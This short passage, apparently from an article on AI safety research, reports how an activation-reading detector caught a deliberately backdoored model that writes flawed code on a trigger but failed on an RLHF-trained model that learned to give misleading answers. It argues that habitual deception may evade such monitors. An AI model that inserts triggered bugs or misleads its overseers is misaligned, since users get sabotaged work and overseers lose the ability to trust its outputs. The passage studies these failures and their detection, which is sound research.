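The difference also matters for detecting misleading answers. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3 percent, on a measure where guessing scores 50, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger. It did little better than guessing on their own RLHF-trained model, though the bugs in their training may have affected this result too. But if a model's misleading answers are a trained habit,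 there may be no hidden plan for a detector to find, and a company would have to check the answers against the facts instead.
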